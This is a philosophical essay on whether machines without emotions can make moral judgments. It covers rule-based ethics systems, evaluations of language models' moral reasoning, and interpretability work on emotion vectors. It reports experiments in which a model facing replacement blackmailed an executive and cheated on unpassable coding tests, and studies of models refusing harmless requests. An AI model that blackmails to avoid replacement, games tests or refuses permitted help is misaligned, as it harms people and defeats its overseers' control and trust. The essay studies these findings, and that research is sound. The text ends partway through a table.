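1. A machine acts ethically if it does the right thing and can justify it by citing an acceptable principle that it is following.
2. It would need free will and intentions to be responsible for what it does, but not to do the right thing and justify it.
3. It needs to take people's suffering into account, but it can do that without having emotions.
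4. Therefore, a machine without free will, intentions or emotions can act ethically.

The first premise requires more than good behavior. A cash machine hands over the right amount of money, but it can't cite a principle of honesty. The Andersons thought such a machine lacks something essential, even if it always gets the answer right.

A critic could reply that citing a principle is easy. Ben can talk about honesty as well as anyone, even if he returns a wallet only because a police officer is watching. We want to know whether the principle led to the act. The Andersons' own systems meet this test, because the principle they display as a justification is the one the program used to choose. We often can't be sure of that with people, and this uncertainty is a serious problem with language models.

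The third premise is more controversial. The Andersons conceded that people need empathy to respond to suffering, and that they can't empathize without having had similar emotions. But they thought engineers might train a machine that felt nothing to give suffering its proper weight. They added that emotions often stop people from doing right, because people get carried away. Damasio's patients made terrible decisions after brain damage had dulled their emotions, but the Andersons replied that humans may have evolved to depend on emotion when making decisions without emotion being necessary for every decision-maker.

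Even if emotions hinder us, we may still need them. Hunger leads people to overeat, but someone who never felt hungry might forget to eat. A machine without emotions needs some other way to notice what people need. Moor suggested giving it a theory of human needs, with a database of the behavior that indicates them. If an old man stops eating and answering the phone, a robot could infer that he is ill or lonely, much as a doctor infers an infection from a patient's fever without having a fever herself.

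Moor answered several other objections in the same practical way. A chess computer plays well without consciousness because it gets the right information and processes it well, and he saw no reason ethics should be different. People may need free will to resist temptation, but engineers could build robots that have no temptations. Robots don't need a procedure that gives the right answer in every situation, since people manage without one. If a robot misbehaves, we can repair it instead of punishing it. In 2009, Moor thought the most serious objection was probably that computers lack common sense. That objection is much weaker when applied to today's language models.

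His comparison with chess raises a difficulty. The rules of chess settle who has won, so we can tell whether a computer plays well without consulting anyone's feelings. Emotivists think nothing similar settles which acts are right. They can agree that an unconscious machine could produce verdicts we approve of, but they would say that the approval comes from us and not from the machine.

### Adding up pleasure and pain

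The simplest way for a machine to take suffering into account is to add it up. According to act utilitarianism, the right act is whichever one is likely to bring about the most good on balance, counting everyone equally. If pleasure is the only good and displeasure the only bad, a machine can calculate a total for each possible act:

Total net pleasure = the sum, over everyone affected, of intensity × duration × probability

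The Andersons suggested measuring intensity from −2 to 2 and duration in days. The machine then chooses the act with the highest total. Suppose a robot can either take a loaf from a bakery for a starving woman and her son or leave it on the shelf.

| Person affected | Take the loaf | Leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 2 × 1 × 0.9 = 1.8 | −2 × 1 × 0.8 = −1.6 |
| Son | 2 × 1 × 0.9 = 1.8 | −2 × 1 × 0.8 = −1.6 |
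| Baker | −1 × 2 × 0.5 = −1.0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.6 | −3.2 |

So the robot should steal the bread, and it can reach this conclusion without pitying anyone. The Andersons thought a machine might follow the theory better than people do. People tend to guess instead of doing the arithmetic, they favor themselves and their friends, and they overlook some of their options.

An emotivist could accept every number in the table. How hungry the woman is and how likely the baker is to notice the theft are factual questions, though hard ones. But the table shows only that taking the loaf would produce more pleasure. To conclude that the robot ought to take it, we need the further claim that we ought to produce as much pleasure as possible, and emotivists think this claim expresses an attitude. The machine didn't work out this claim itself, since the programmers chose it.

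Some of the numbers may also reflect attitudes. In the table, a day of starvation counts as exactly twice as bad as a day of annoyance, and it is hard to say what measurement would confirm this. If we rated the baker's distress at −2 for four days and were certain of it, taking the loaf would total −4.4, and the robot should not take it.

Badger describes a similar problem in *The Morality Machine*. He asked his students to write a set of principles for deciding every moral case, and some wanted a rule against causing suffering, so that nobody could divert a runaway trolley towards one person to save five. In reply, Badger asks readers to imagine that the trolley would only cut off the person's foot. He suspects many people would now divert it, so the rule would have to forbid causing *significant* suffering, and someone would have to decide whether losing a whole leg was significant. He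 thinks that decision would be very difficult for machines because it is so subjective.

### A patient who refuses treatment

The Andersons regarded the utilitarian sum as a starting point. Critics object that maximizing it can sacrifice one person's rights for the benefit of others, and the Andersons preferred the view of the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that we have several duties and that any of them can be overridden by a stronger one. Ross's theory doesn't include a procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a particular case. The Andersons tried to get a computer to learn such a procedure from cases on which experts agreed.

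They chose a common medical dilemma in which a competent adult patient refuses the treatment a doctor or nurse recommends. The doctor or nurse can either try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision. The three relevant duties are to respect the patient's autonomy, to do no harm, and to promote the patient's welfare. Each option gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to 2 for full satisfaction.

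Suppose a woman refuses an antibiotic for a dangerous infection because she has an irrational fear of pills. The scores might look like this.

| Duty | Try again | Accept her decision | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect autonomy | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Do no harm | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Promote welfare | 2 | −2 | 4 |

The computer learned how to weigh these differences as follows:

1. The researchers gave it four cases along with the option that ethicists preferred in each. They also gave it the same cases with the options reversed, as examples of wrong answers.
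2. It started from the hypothesis that every option is better than every other, which fits the right answers but also fits the wrong ones.
3. It added and refined conditions on the differences until the hypothesis fitted all the right answers and none of the wrong ones.
4. The researchers checked the result against the other 14 cases that their scoring allowed. It agreed with the ethicists every time.

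The principle it learned was that the doctor should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of the duty to do no harm or a serious violation of the duty to promote the patient's welfare. So the doctor should try again with the woman who fears pills. If she understood that she might die and refused because of a settled religious conviction, her decision would be fully autonomous and the doctor should accept it. The doctor should also accept her refusal if she was afraid of a cream that would only clear up a mild rash, since she would suffer no harm and lose only a small benefit.

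The Andersons used this principle in two systems. With MedEthEx, a doctor or nurse answered questions about a case, and the system turned the answers into scores and gave advice with a justification. EthEl reminded elderly patients to take their medicine. A doctor entered how much harm a missed dose could do and how many hours it would take for that harm to occur, and the scores for harm rose as time passed. When the scores were high enough, EthEl reminded the patient, and it eventually contacted the doctor if the patient kept ignoring the reminders.

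The Andersons believed that nobody had stated this principle before, which is impressive for a system that learned from four cases. But the principle covers only one kind of dilemma, with two options. In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) notes that people can trace how a system like MedEthEx reaches its recommendations, but he thinks such systems are too rigid to handle context and unusual cases.

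### Where the machine's values come from

An emotivist would make the more basic objection that MedEthEx was right in all 14 test cases only in the sense that it agreed with ethicists. The Andersons took the ethicists' answers from a book on medical decisions and assumed that other experts would agree. If those answers express attitudes, MedEthEx found a concise summary of what some ethicists approve of. The scores also depend on attitudes, because someone has to decide whether a patient's fear makes her decision less than fully autonomous and how serious it is to let her forgo a benefit.

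The Andersons would reply that experts can agree because there are right answers for them to find. They rejected the view that morality is relative to a society because it would prevent us from criticizing societies that practice slavery. But an emotivist can condemn slavery in any society. Ethicists might also agree because people with a similar education have similar attitudes, so their agreement doesn't show which side is right.

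Other researchers have openly based a machine's ethics on people's attitudes. In 2005, Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki proposed that household robots should search the web for how people usually react to an act, and follow the majority. They thought it would be safer to imitate millions of people than a few ethicists. But the majority is sometimes wrong, and owners might want a robot to behave better than average.

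We can defend these machines by pointing out that people also get their first values from others. Ana learned from her parents that stealing was wrong, long before she could have explained why. If MedEthEx makes no moral judgments because its values came from other people, then it seems that Ana doesn't make any either.

I think this is a good reply to the complaint about where the values came from. Ayer left the causes of our moral feelings to psychology, so an emotivist has no reason to care whether an attitude is inherited. But he does care whether the learner ends up with one. Ana came to disapprove of stealing, whereas MedEthEx contains a list of conditions on numbers, and we need a further argument that the list amounts to approving or disapproving of anything.

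Ana can also reconsider what her parents taught her. Marcello Guarini, who trained a neural network to classify cases of killing and letting die, argued that a machine unable to question its first lessons would be safe only if its designer had made no moral mistakes. MedEthEx could refine its principle, but only when people gave it new cases with the answers.

### A Kantian machine

A machine wouldn't need to inherit any values if it could derive morality from reason alone, as Kant hoped people could. In 2006, Tom Powers considered how engineers might program Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same maxim. The machine would turn a maxim into a rule for everyone and classify the act as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. It would then check whether the new rule contradicted any rule it had already accepted.

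To apply this to Kant's example of a false promise, the machine would have to know that lenders stop believing promises if nobody keeps them. Logic alone can't establish that, so Powers thought the machine would need a theory of common sense, with assumptions that usually hold but have exceptions. Language models could probably supply much of this knowledge today.

Conflicts between rules are a more difficult problem. Suppose the machine considers "always tell the truth" and "always protect people from murderers". Each may seem acceptable on its own, but they conflict when a murderer asks where his victim is hiding. If the machine keeps whichever rule it accepted first, its ethics will depend on the order in which it considered them. Powers recognized that the machine would need rules of priority. Unless Kant's test can provide these, the programmers will have to, and an emotivist will say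 that the machine's ethics again express the programmers' attitudes.

The German philosopher Dieter Schönecker thinks that a Kantian machine is impossible for a different reason. He argues that Kant's own theory requires moral feeling:

1. A moral agent must recognize that the moral law binds it.
2. According to Kant, we recognize this through a feeling, respect for the law.
3. Computers have no feelings.
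4. Therefore, computers cannot be moral agents in Kant's sense.

Kant wrote in a late work that a person with no moral feeling would be "morally dead". If Schönecker is right, even Kant, the best-known moral rationalist, agrees with sentimentalists that a being without feelings can't be moral, though he doesn't think feeling determines what is right.

The second premise is controversial. On the usual reading of Kant, respect is only an effect of recognizing the moral law. He also held that a being with no desires that could conflict with the law, such as God, would not feel respect for it. This suggests that people need the feeling because they are tempted to do wrong, so Moor's robots without temptations might not need it. Schönecker could answer that a computer without temptations still isn't a perfectly rational being, because it may not recognize any law as binding. But a rationalist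 who disagrees with Kant about respect can drop this part of his theory.

### An adviser that takes its values from the user

A machine could help people with ethics without having any values of its own. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, imagine software that helps people live up to the values they already have. Suppose Ana cares about the welfare of hens but has no time in the supermarket to find out how each farm treats them. The adviser could do it for her:

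1. Ana tells the adviser what she values, or it asks her questions and works this out from her answers.
2. It gathers the relevant facts, such as how much space the hens on each farm have.
3. It ranks the eggs by how well they fit her values.
4. It tells her which ones she ought to buy.

Giubilini and Savulescu based the adviser on the American philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", who knows every non-moral fact and judges consistently, impartially and without passion. Firth's observer was supposed to give the same verdict for everyone, but the adviser's verdicts depend on the user's values. Its "you ought to buy these eggs" is short for "if you care about animal welfare, you ought to buy these eggs".

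An emotivist can accept all of this. Ana supplies the disapproval of cruel farms, and the software supplies facts and consistency, which Ayer thought were what people really argue about when they argue about ethics. Giubilini and Savulescu don't take a side on emotivism, but they concede that if judging something wrong is a matter of disapproving of it, the adviser can't do that for the user. On this view, only Ana makes a moral judgment, and she makes it when she endorses the advice.

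They argue that software could still take over two jobs that emotions do badly: standing in for calculations we have no time to make, and drawing our attention to what matters morally. Disgust, for example, may alert someone to a real problem, but it needn't be a response to anything morally relevant, and it leads some people to condemn gay sex.

The adviser would be less useful in the hardest cases. Adam, the man in Sparrow's example who consults an app about his father's treatment, doesn't know how to weigh his father's life against the lives of three strangers. An adviser that asked him for his values would be asking him the question he needs help with. Giubilini and Savulescu think it could at least help people reconsider their principles. A utilitarian who learns from the adviser that his principles require him to give away most of his income may decide to give more, or decide that he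 isn't a utilitarian.

Such an adviser would also help people with bad values. If Ben cares only about getting free stationery, it could tell him when the supply cupboard is unattended. Giubilini and Savulescu therefore propose "moral filters", chosen with the help of experts, which might prevent the software from giving any advice about killing or stealing. They defend these filters as we defend laws, on the practical ground that people have to live together. An emotivist may well want the filters too, but will point out that with them, the adviser's values no longer come only from the user.

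### Testing how language models reason

Moor and the Andersons both thought that people should judge a machine's ethics partly by its justifications. Moor's reason was that people so often disagree about verdicts. But researchers have mostly tested language models on their verdicts. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 evaluations from 2020 to 2025. All but one assessed the models' verdicts, while 27 assessed the quality of their reasoning. Three-quarters compared the verdicts with a reference answer, often the opinions of online workers. An emotivist would say that such a test measures how well a model predicts people's attitudes.

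Nearly all the evaluations also used short descriptions written to highlight what was morally important. A researcher who writes "Ben takes a box of pens home without asking" has already picked out the relevant event from a day at the office. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99 percent of the work for the model and testing it on the rest.

Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, describes several newer tests, most of them by his own laboratory.

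| What models had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Analyze 12 cases in writing, for judges who didn't know which answers came from people | Judges rated the models at least as highly as people, but the models lost ground when researchers added irrelevant detail |
| Pick out the morally relevant facts in 1,000 cases, with and without distractions | Distractions made little difference to capable models |
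| Analyze cases from a test called MoReBench, which researchers scored against criteria written by philosophers | The best models scored about 60 to 70 percent |
| Write the MoReBench criteria themselves | Models scored up to 89 percent |
| Make coherent choices between pairs of statements | One model without assistant training scored 10 percent, and the best models 70 to 80 percent |

MoReBench mainly tests reasoning. For the case of the pens, a philosopher's criteria might include noticing who owns the pens, asking whether the company allows employees to take them, and considering how little harm it would do. A score of 60 or 70 percent is hard to interpret because nobody had measured how well people do at the same task. When Lazar's laboratory gave models the instructions the philosophers had followed and asked them to write criteria, the scores rose. The researchers also found that some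 of the philosophers' criteria were ambiguous, and that models scored better once these were clarified. So the lower scores may be due as much to the test as to the models' reasoning.

The coherence test compared a model's choices across many cases. The researchers took a statement about something good or bad and wrote seven versions that differed only in how much was at stake, such as the number of lives saved. They asked the model to choose between each version and an unrelated statement, 20 times for each pair. A coherent model should choose saving lives more often as the number of lives goes up. If it prefers saving ten people to a new library, but prefers the library to saving a hundred, it is hard to say what it values.

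This test matters to expressivists and rationalists, because both expect someone who makes moral judgments to be fairly consistent. Seventy or 80 percent is much better than 10, but it still leaves many odd choices. The models were more coherent on topics close to their safety training, and Lazar suspects the values they learned in training may not carry over to unfamiliar topics.

He concludes that the best models can now reason well about a single case in writing, and that they probably reason about ethics better than the average person. His laboratory designed most of these tests, and OpenAI has funded some of his work, so it would be good for others to repeat them. The tests also used mostly written cases. The laboratory has labeled 190 video clips for a further test, but it has no human results for comparison.

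A model that analyzes a case well may still act badly. In another of the laboratory's studies, researchers asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, when helping would harm no one. OpenAI's GPT models refused these requests almost as often as requests they had good reason to refuse. xAI's Grok helped with many requests it should have refused. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini were better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Lazar attributes these errors to training rather than a lack of ability, but a person who wants help with an absurd rule is refused either way.

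### Does it matter if the reasons are made up?

People could check that MedEthEx had used a principle it cited, but a language model's explanation may have little to do with how it reached its verdict. Snoswell and colleagues found that none of the 69 evaluations had tested whether the models' justifications were the real basis for their verdicts.

Brophy thinks we can decide whether to use these models without knowing this. He assumes they have no moral understanding and proposes ten criteria for judging what they do. A model's verdicts should fall within the range people can reasonably defend, take account of context, fit a stable set of values, and acknowledge reasonable disagreement. For safety, the model should resist attempts to trick it, accept correction, and be trustworthy. It should also work without constant supervision, respond imaginatively to new problems, and give reasons that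 people can use to assess it.

Those reasons need not be the ones that produced the verdict. Brophy uses the term "sound confabulation" for a good justification that a model makes up afterwards. He expects critics to call this moral fakery, and he accepts the comparison with an actor who plays a virtuous man, as long as the actor reliably does what a virtuous man would do. Citing Haidt, he replies that people also make up reasons after the fact.

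A made-up reason is a poor guide to what a model will do next. Suppose a chatbot tells Ben not to take the pens because they belong to the company. If that was its real reason, it should not object if he takes home pens he bought himself. If it made the reason up, we can't predict what it will say. Because Brophy wants models to be reliable, he has his own reason to care whether the reasons they give are real. We can partly test this by changing the fact the model cites and seeing whether its verdict changes too.

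Lazar asks whether a machine that is good at ethics but feels nothing would be a counterexample to sentimentalism. Such a machine would be strong evidence against the view that a being without feelings couldn't even identify the reasons for and against an act. But language models learned about ethics from text written by people who have feelings, so a sentimentalist can reply that if no one had ever felt anything, there would have been nothing for the models to learn.

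A perfect score on MoReBench would also be consistent with emotivism. A model may know what people count as a reason against stealing without being against stealing, just as an atheist can say which acts the Church regards as sins. Some recent research also makes it reasonable to ask whether models rely on internal states that work like emotions when they answer moral questions. If they do, their success might not be an example of reasoning without emotion.

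## Could a machine's moral claims express attitudes of its own?

When an office chatbot tells Ben that taking the pens would be stealing, and that stealing is wrong, an expressivist asks what state those words express and whose it is. The argument from expression is that there is no such state, because machines have no feelings. That follows only if the state must be a feeling, which only some views require.

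### What does a moral claim have to express?

In Stevenson's theory, emotive meaning belongs to words, so a chatbot's sentences can have it even if the chatbot feels nothing. To make a sincere judgment, the chatbot would also need an attitude, but Stevenson identified attitudes by their causes and effects.

On Gibbard's 1990 theory, the state that a moral claim expresses is acceptance of a norm. Someone who accepts a norm against stealing is, roughly, disposed to avow it in discussion, defend it when challenged, and let it guide what she plans and does. This description doesn't mention feelings, but Gibbard explained wrongness partly in terms of guilt and resentment, so to call theft wrong is to accept norms on which it makes sense for the thief to feel guilty. A machine might accept such norms without being capable of guilt, just as a man who has never been jealous can think that his friend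 has no reason to be jealous. But the man has had other emotions, and a being that had never had any might not understand what the norm was about.

| View | State of a sincere speaker | Must the speaker be able to feel? |
|---|---|---|
| Ayer's emotivism | A feeling of moral disapproval | Yes |
| Prinz's sentimentalism | A lasting disposition to feel anger or guilt | Yes, though not at that moment |
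| Stevenson's emotivism | An attitude, identified by its causes and effects | Not obviously |
| Gibbard's norm theory | Acceptance of norms about guilt and resentment | No, unless understanding the norms requires it |
| Gibbard's later theory | Something like a plan | No |

Experiments on language models can reveal responses to emotional text, functional attitudes or feelings, which are easy to confuse. A response to emotional text is any change in output that emotional words cause, as when a translation program turns an angry English letter into an angry French one. A functional attitude is a state that affects behavior the way being for or against something does. If a system had a functional attitude against stealing, learning that an act was theft would lead it to object, refuse to help and warn people in many different situations. A feeling is an experience, such as the heat of anger.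 A system could respond to emotional text without having functional attitudes, and could have functional attitudes without feeling anything.

### Are emotions feelings?

Even the views that require emotion exclude machines only if emotions are feelings. Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, calls the usual argument naïve:

1. Anything that has emotions must be able to feel.
2. Machines cannot feel.
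3. Therefore, machines cannot have emotions.

The best-known support for the first premise comes from the American psychologist William James, who proposed in 1884 that our bodies react as soon as we perceive something exciting, and that the emotion is our feeling of those reactions. On his view, when Ana sees a thief snatch a wallet, her heart pounds and her fists clench, and her anger is her feeling of these changes. If James was right, a chatbot can't be angry, because it has no body. A robot with a pump that sped up at the sight of a thief wouldn't be angry either, unless it felt the pump speed up.

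James limited his theory to emotions with a distinct bodily expression. He allowed that some feelings of pleasure and displeasure have no obvious bodily expression, and calm disapproval of a fraud in another country may be one of them. So a being might not need a body like ours to disapprove of fraud, but on this view it would still need to feel something.

Vaidya thinks that some emotions consist of judgments rather than bodily reactions or feelings. His main example is anger, and he argues from the fact that people can regulate their emotions. Suppose Ana learns that Ben has lied to her. She breathes slowly until her pulse is normal and she no longer feels agitated, but she still holds the lie against him and means to confront him. It seems natural to say that she is still angry. If so, neither the bodily reaction nor the feeling is essential to anger, and a machine that could make the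 right judgments could be angry too. Vaidya accepts that rage is different, because it has to feel a certain way. His argument also concerns machines with general intelligence, and he doesn't base it on how current language models work.

A defender of the feeling theory can reply that Ana counts as angry only because she felt something earlier, and would again if she stopped controlling herself. Suppose Ben believes that a shopkeeper cheated him thirty years ago, but he has never cared about it. He makes the judgment, but he doesn't seem to be angry.

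Emotivists have another reason not to accept Vaidya's theory. If anger consists of a judgment that someone has done wrong, they can't use anger to explain what moral judgment is without circularity. Their account of indignation risked the same problem.

Functionalists identify an emotion by its causes and effects. Fear, for example, is a state that threats typically cause and that directs attention to the threat and prepares the creature to escape. In principle, silicon could support such a state just as a brain could. But functionalists still have to decide which causes and effects are essential to an emotion. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) compares pairs of emotions that differ in one main respect. Visceral disgust includes a bodily reaction, but moral disapproval does not. Anger responds to a slight against oneself, whereas indignation responds to the violation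 of a norm. On this account, the emotions closest to moral judgment are among those that depend least on having a body.

### Borrowed attitudes

Some philosophers think that a language model's moral claims do express attitudes, but other people's. Dogkas, in *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A language model arranges words according to statistical patterns in human writing. It doesn't understand them, and nothing connects it to moral facts.
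2. So its moral claims don't report moral facts. They have the form of expressions of attitude.
3. The model has no inner life, so it has no attitudes of its own.
4. Therefore, its claims express a statistical average of the attitudes in its training text.

Dogkas calls this "mechanical expressivism". He worries that people who rely on such models for moral advice will gradually lose sight of minority views, because the models treat unusual opinions as noise. That could happen whether or not the models have attitudes.

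The word "average" is misleading. If half of a population condemns euthanasia and the other half defends it, the average is a lukewarm attitude that hardly anyone has. Developers also train models further after they have learned from human writing, which changes the models' preferences. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, with an earlier version that had only learned to predict text. When asked to choose between activities, the two had very similar preferences, except that the finished model was consistently less inclined towards harmful tasks. So the further training changed its preferences most where ethics was involved.

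Dogkas could answer that the model then expresses attitudes borrowed from the company that trained it. But an attitude can come from someone else and still be one's own, like Ana's disapproval of stealing.

So the argument depends on the claim that the model has no attitudes. Dogkas defends this claim partly by appealing to the American philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following rules for matching symbols. The answers make sense to the people outside, but the person inside understands none of them. If this shows that programs don't understand words, the chatbot can't mean anything by "the pens belong to the company" either. That problem would apply to everything a machine says, and it has no special connection with ethics or emotion. Many philosophers also reject Searle's conclusion, some because they think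 the whole system might understand Chinese even if the person doesn't.

Dogkas's other reason is that the model has no conscious feelings. He takes human expressivism to be rooted in feeling, which is true of Ayer's version. But on Gibbard's version, the absence of feelings doesn't by itself show that the model accepts no norms.

### An ethics of its own

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, agrees that today's machines have no ethics of their own. On this view, "AI ethics" is really the ethics of the people who design and train the machines. But Lu thinks that this could change, and proposes three conditions for it:

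| Condition | What the machine must be able to do | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Moral reasoning | Work out which moral principles it should follow | Producing plausible verdicts |
| Moral intentionality | Intend to do right because of principles it has worked out | Following rules that designers gave it |
| Moral reflection | Examine its principles and revise them when they conflict | Adjusting its behavior to earn rewards |

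Lu describes all three in terms of what a system can do, and none requires consciousness or emotion. Lu illustrates the difference with two game-playing programs. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people could explain its success by its speed and the rules its designers had given it. AlphaGo, a later program that plays Go, developed new strategies that professional players then studied. Lu thinks it is natural to credit AlphaGo with understanding Go. Similarly, if a machine developed moral principles that nobody had taught it, applied them to new cases, and influenced how people thought, the best explanation might be that it had an ethics of its own.

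In Go, we can tell a brilliant new move from a blunder by seeing who wins. If a machine announced a new moral principle, we would have no such test. That makes moral insight harder to recognize, but it matters less for Lu's purpose, because a machine could have an ethics of its own even if that ethics were thoroughly bad.

A more serious problem is that Lu's first condition may exclude most people. Ana has never worked out which moral theory she ought to follow, yet her ethics are surely her own. Lu also gives a weak reason for saying that language models fail the condition. Lu says we should judge machines by their capacities rather than the processes behind them, but dismisses the models' apparent moral reasoning partly because the process that produces it is next-word prediction.

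Lu concludes that emotivism is ill-suited to such a machine, because the machine could reason, intend and reflect without emotions. The same goes for theories on which moral judgments express desires. Lu thinks standard cognitivism has trouble too, because the machine may not have beliefs in the human sense. An emotivist will reply that a machine without emotions doesn't have ethics. Lu can't rule this out, since Lu proposes the conditions only as a working threshold.

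But Lu's machine fits one kind of expressivism fairly well. Lu describes a moral intention as a plan-like state that commits the machine to a course of action for a moral reason, and points out that people can intend to keep a promise without any strong desire to. On Gibbard's later theory, a moral judgment is something like a plan. An expressivist of this kind could say that the machine's moral claims express its plans in the same way that ours express our plans.

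### Adding an emotion to the story

Whether any existing model comes close to having attitudes is partly an empirical question. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, tested whether emotional wording changes the moral ratings models give. They took 4,678 contested situations from a collection based on an internet forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then wrote two new versions of each, one with a positive emotion and one with a negative one. For example, it added "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse" to "buying a purebred puppy from a reputable breeder instead of adopting from a shelter". Seven models rated every version from 1 (a clear moral violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable or praiseworthy).

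The researchers also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, arranged in groups of four. In one group, a woman expects her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary, or because she cheated on him. The researchers counted a reversal when adding an emotion led a model to rate a group's unreasonable claims above its reasonable ones.

| Rater | Change with positive emotion | Change with negative emotion | Reversals, positive / negative |
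|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |
| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 | Not tested |

Positive emotions generally raised the ratings, and negative emotions lowered them in five of the seven models. The smallest models' ratings changed most. An average change near zero can hide changes in both directions. Gemini's ratings barely moved on average, but the changes for individual situations had a standard deviation of about one point.

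Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't share the models' systematic bias. That is a lot to infer from four people who rated 100 situations, especially since a negative emotion lowered one person's average rating by 0.26 and raised another's by 0.85.

In the experiments on disgust, researchers tried to make the judges themselves feel something, but here they only told the models what the narrator felt, which can be relevant to a moral judgment. Remorse raised the models' ratings although it is a negative emotion, and relief could lower them. A human judge might also be more lenient towards an offender who shows remorse, and might suspect that someone who feels relieved had something to hide.

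This is clear evidence that the models respond to emotional text, but it isn't evidence about whether they feel. It counts somewhat against functional attitudes in the smaller models. If a model's view of who deserves dinner reverses when the speaker mentions her mood, that view isn't responding to the facts as a settled attitude would. The larger models did better. Similarly, *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) reports that fixed emotional phrases at the start of a prompt usually changed models' accuracy on standard tests only slightly.

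### Looking for emotions inside a model

Researchers can also look for emotion-like states inside a model and see what happens when they change them. Sofroniew and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. They had the model write short stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions, such as calm or desperation, with 1,200 stories for each.
2. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity.
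3. They averaged the activity for each emotion and subtracted the average for all the emotions. This left a pattern for each one, which they called an emotion vector.
4. They strengthened or weakened a vector while the model was working, which they called steering, and measured how its behavior changed.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. As the dose rose to dangerous levels in a user's message about taking Tylenol for his back, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active, although only the number had changed.

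The vectors also affected the model's choices. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and rated each activity with an Elo score, as used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, and "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" scored 583. Strengthening the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and strengthening the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

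Steering could also make the model behave badly. In one test, the model played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that an early version of the model resorted to blackmail 22 percent of the time. Strengthening the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72 percent, and strengthening the "calm" vector lowered it to zero. The released version rarely blackmails anyone. In another test, the model had to write code to pass tests that no honest solution could pass. As the researchers turned the "desperate" vector from strongly negative to strongly positive, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 percent to about 70 percent. Sometimes the model cheated while writing calm, methodical prose, so unemotional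 wording doesn't rule out a state like desperation.

These are functional states in a fairly strong sense, because particular situations activate them and they change what the model does. Anthropic was studying its own product, but other groups have found similar patterns. Sofroniew and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues found emotion patterns in language models that predict how people rate the emotional tone of words in several languages.

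Desperation is not moral disapproval, however. The finding closest to disapproval is that the "angry" vector became active when the model refused harmful requests, such as one for help designing features to addict children. This could be a functional version of indignation. But it doesn't show that the vector caused the refusals, and the main steering experiments measured preferences and misconduct, not moral judgments.

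It is also unclear whose states they are. The same vectors represent the emotions of the user, of characters in stories and of the assistant the model plays. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, who has to get inside a character's head. An actor can play a thief without approving of stealing, but the theft is only pretend. When a model playing an assistant writes and sends the threatening email, the difference between playing a blackmailer and being one is much smaller, at least for the person who receives it.

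The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, not a lasting mood. A person who gets terrible news stays sad while she reads a cheerful sentence. The researchers found no similar continuous activity in the model, though their methods could have missed it. The lack of continuous activity matters less for moral attitudes than for moods. If disapproval is a lasting disposition, as Prinz holds, Ana has it even when she is asleep, and a model could have one without constant activity.

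Zare compares these findings with four standards that two philosophers, Herrmann and Levinstein, proposed for deciding whether a language model has something like a belief. The evidence is strongest that the model uses the representation, since steering changes the model's behavior. There is weaker evidence that the representation is coherent and works the same way across subjects. The remaining standard, accuracy, has no direct equivalent for emotions. Anger can't be accurate, but it can be appropriate, and we need moral standards to judge whether it is.

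Zare concludes that current models have a limited functional organization of emotion but no emotional character. To have emotional character, a system would need a body, or something similar, that it had to maintain, so that events could go well or badly for it. It would also need a continuous history and a model of itself that tied this history to lasting values. These conditions are plausible for character but probably too demanding for a single attitude. For example, a man with severe amnesia who forgets each day by the next can still disapprove of a theft he sees.

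None of this shows that the model feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues say that their results don't imply subjective experience. An emotivist who requires felt disapproval can therefore accept every result and still deny that the model makes moral judgments, but an expressivist who requires only a functional attitude has to take the results more seriously.

### Do models act on the values they state?

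If a chatbot has a standing attitude against stealing, its actions should match its statements. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared the values models stated with the actions they chose, using about 14,800 actions on 11 social topics in 12 cultures. It found substantial mismatches that varied by model and situation.

Models give advice in conversation more often than they choose from lists, so *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) presents 4,941 scenarios in which someone asks for guidance. For example, a nurse might ask whether to leave her job to care for her father. The model first labels each of ten values, such as security, achievement, tradition and benevolence, as one its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on. Separately, it writes the advice, either straight away or after reasoning in four steps. Other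 models then identify which values the advice encourages. A score of 1 means the advice matches the stated values perfectly. The researchers ran four models on the same 500 scenarios.

| Model | Advice straight away | Advice after reasoning | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
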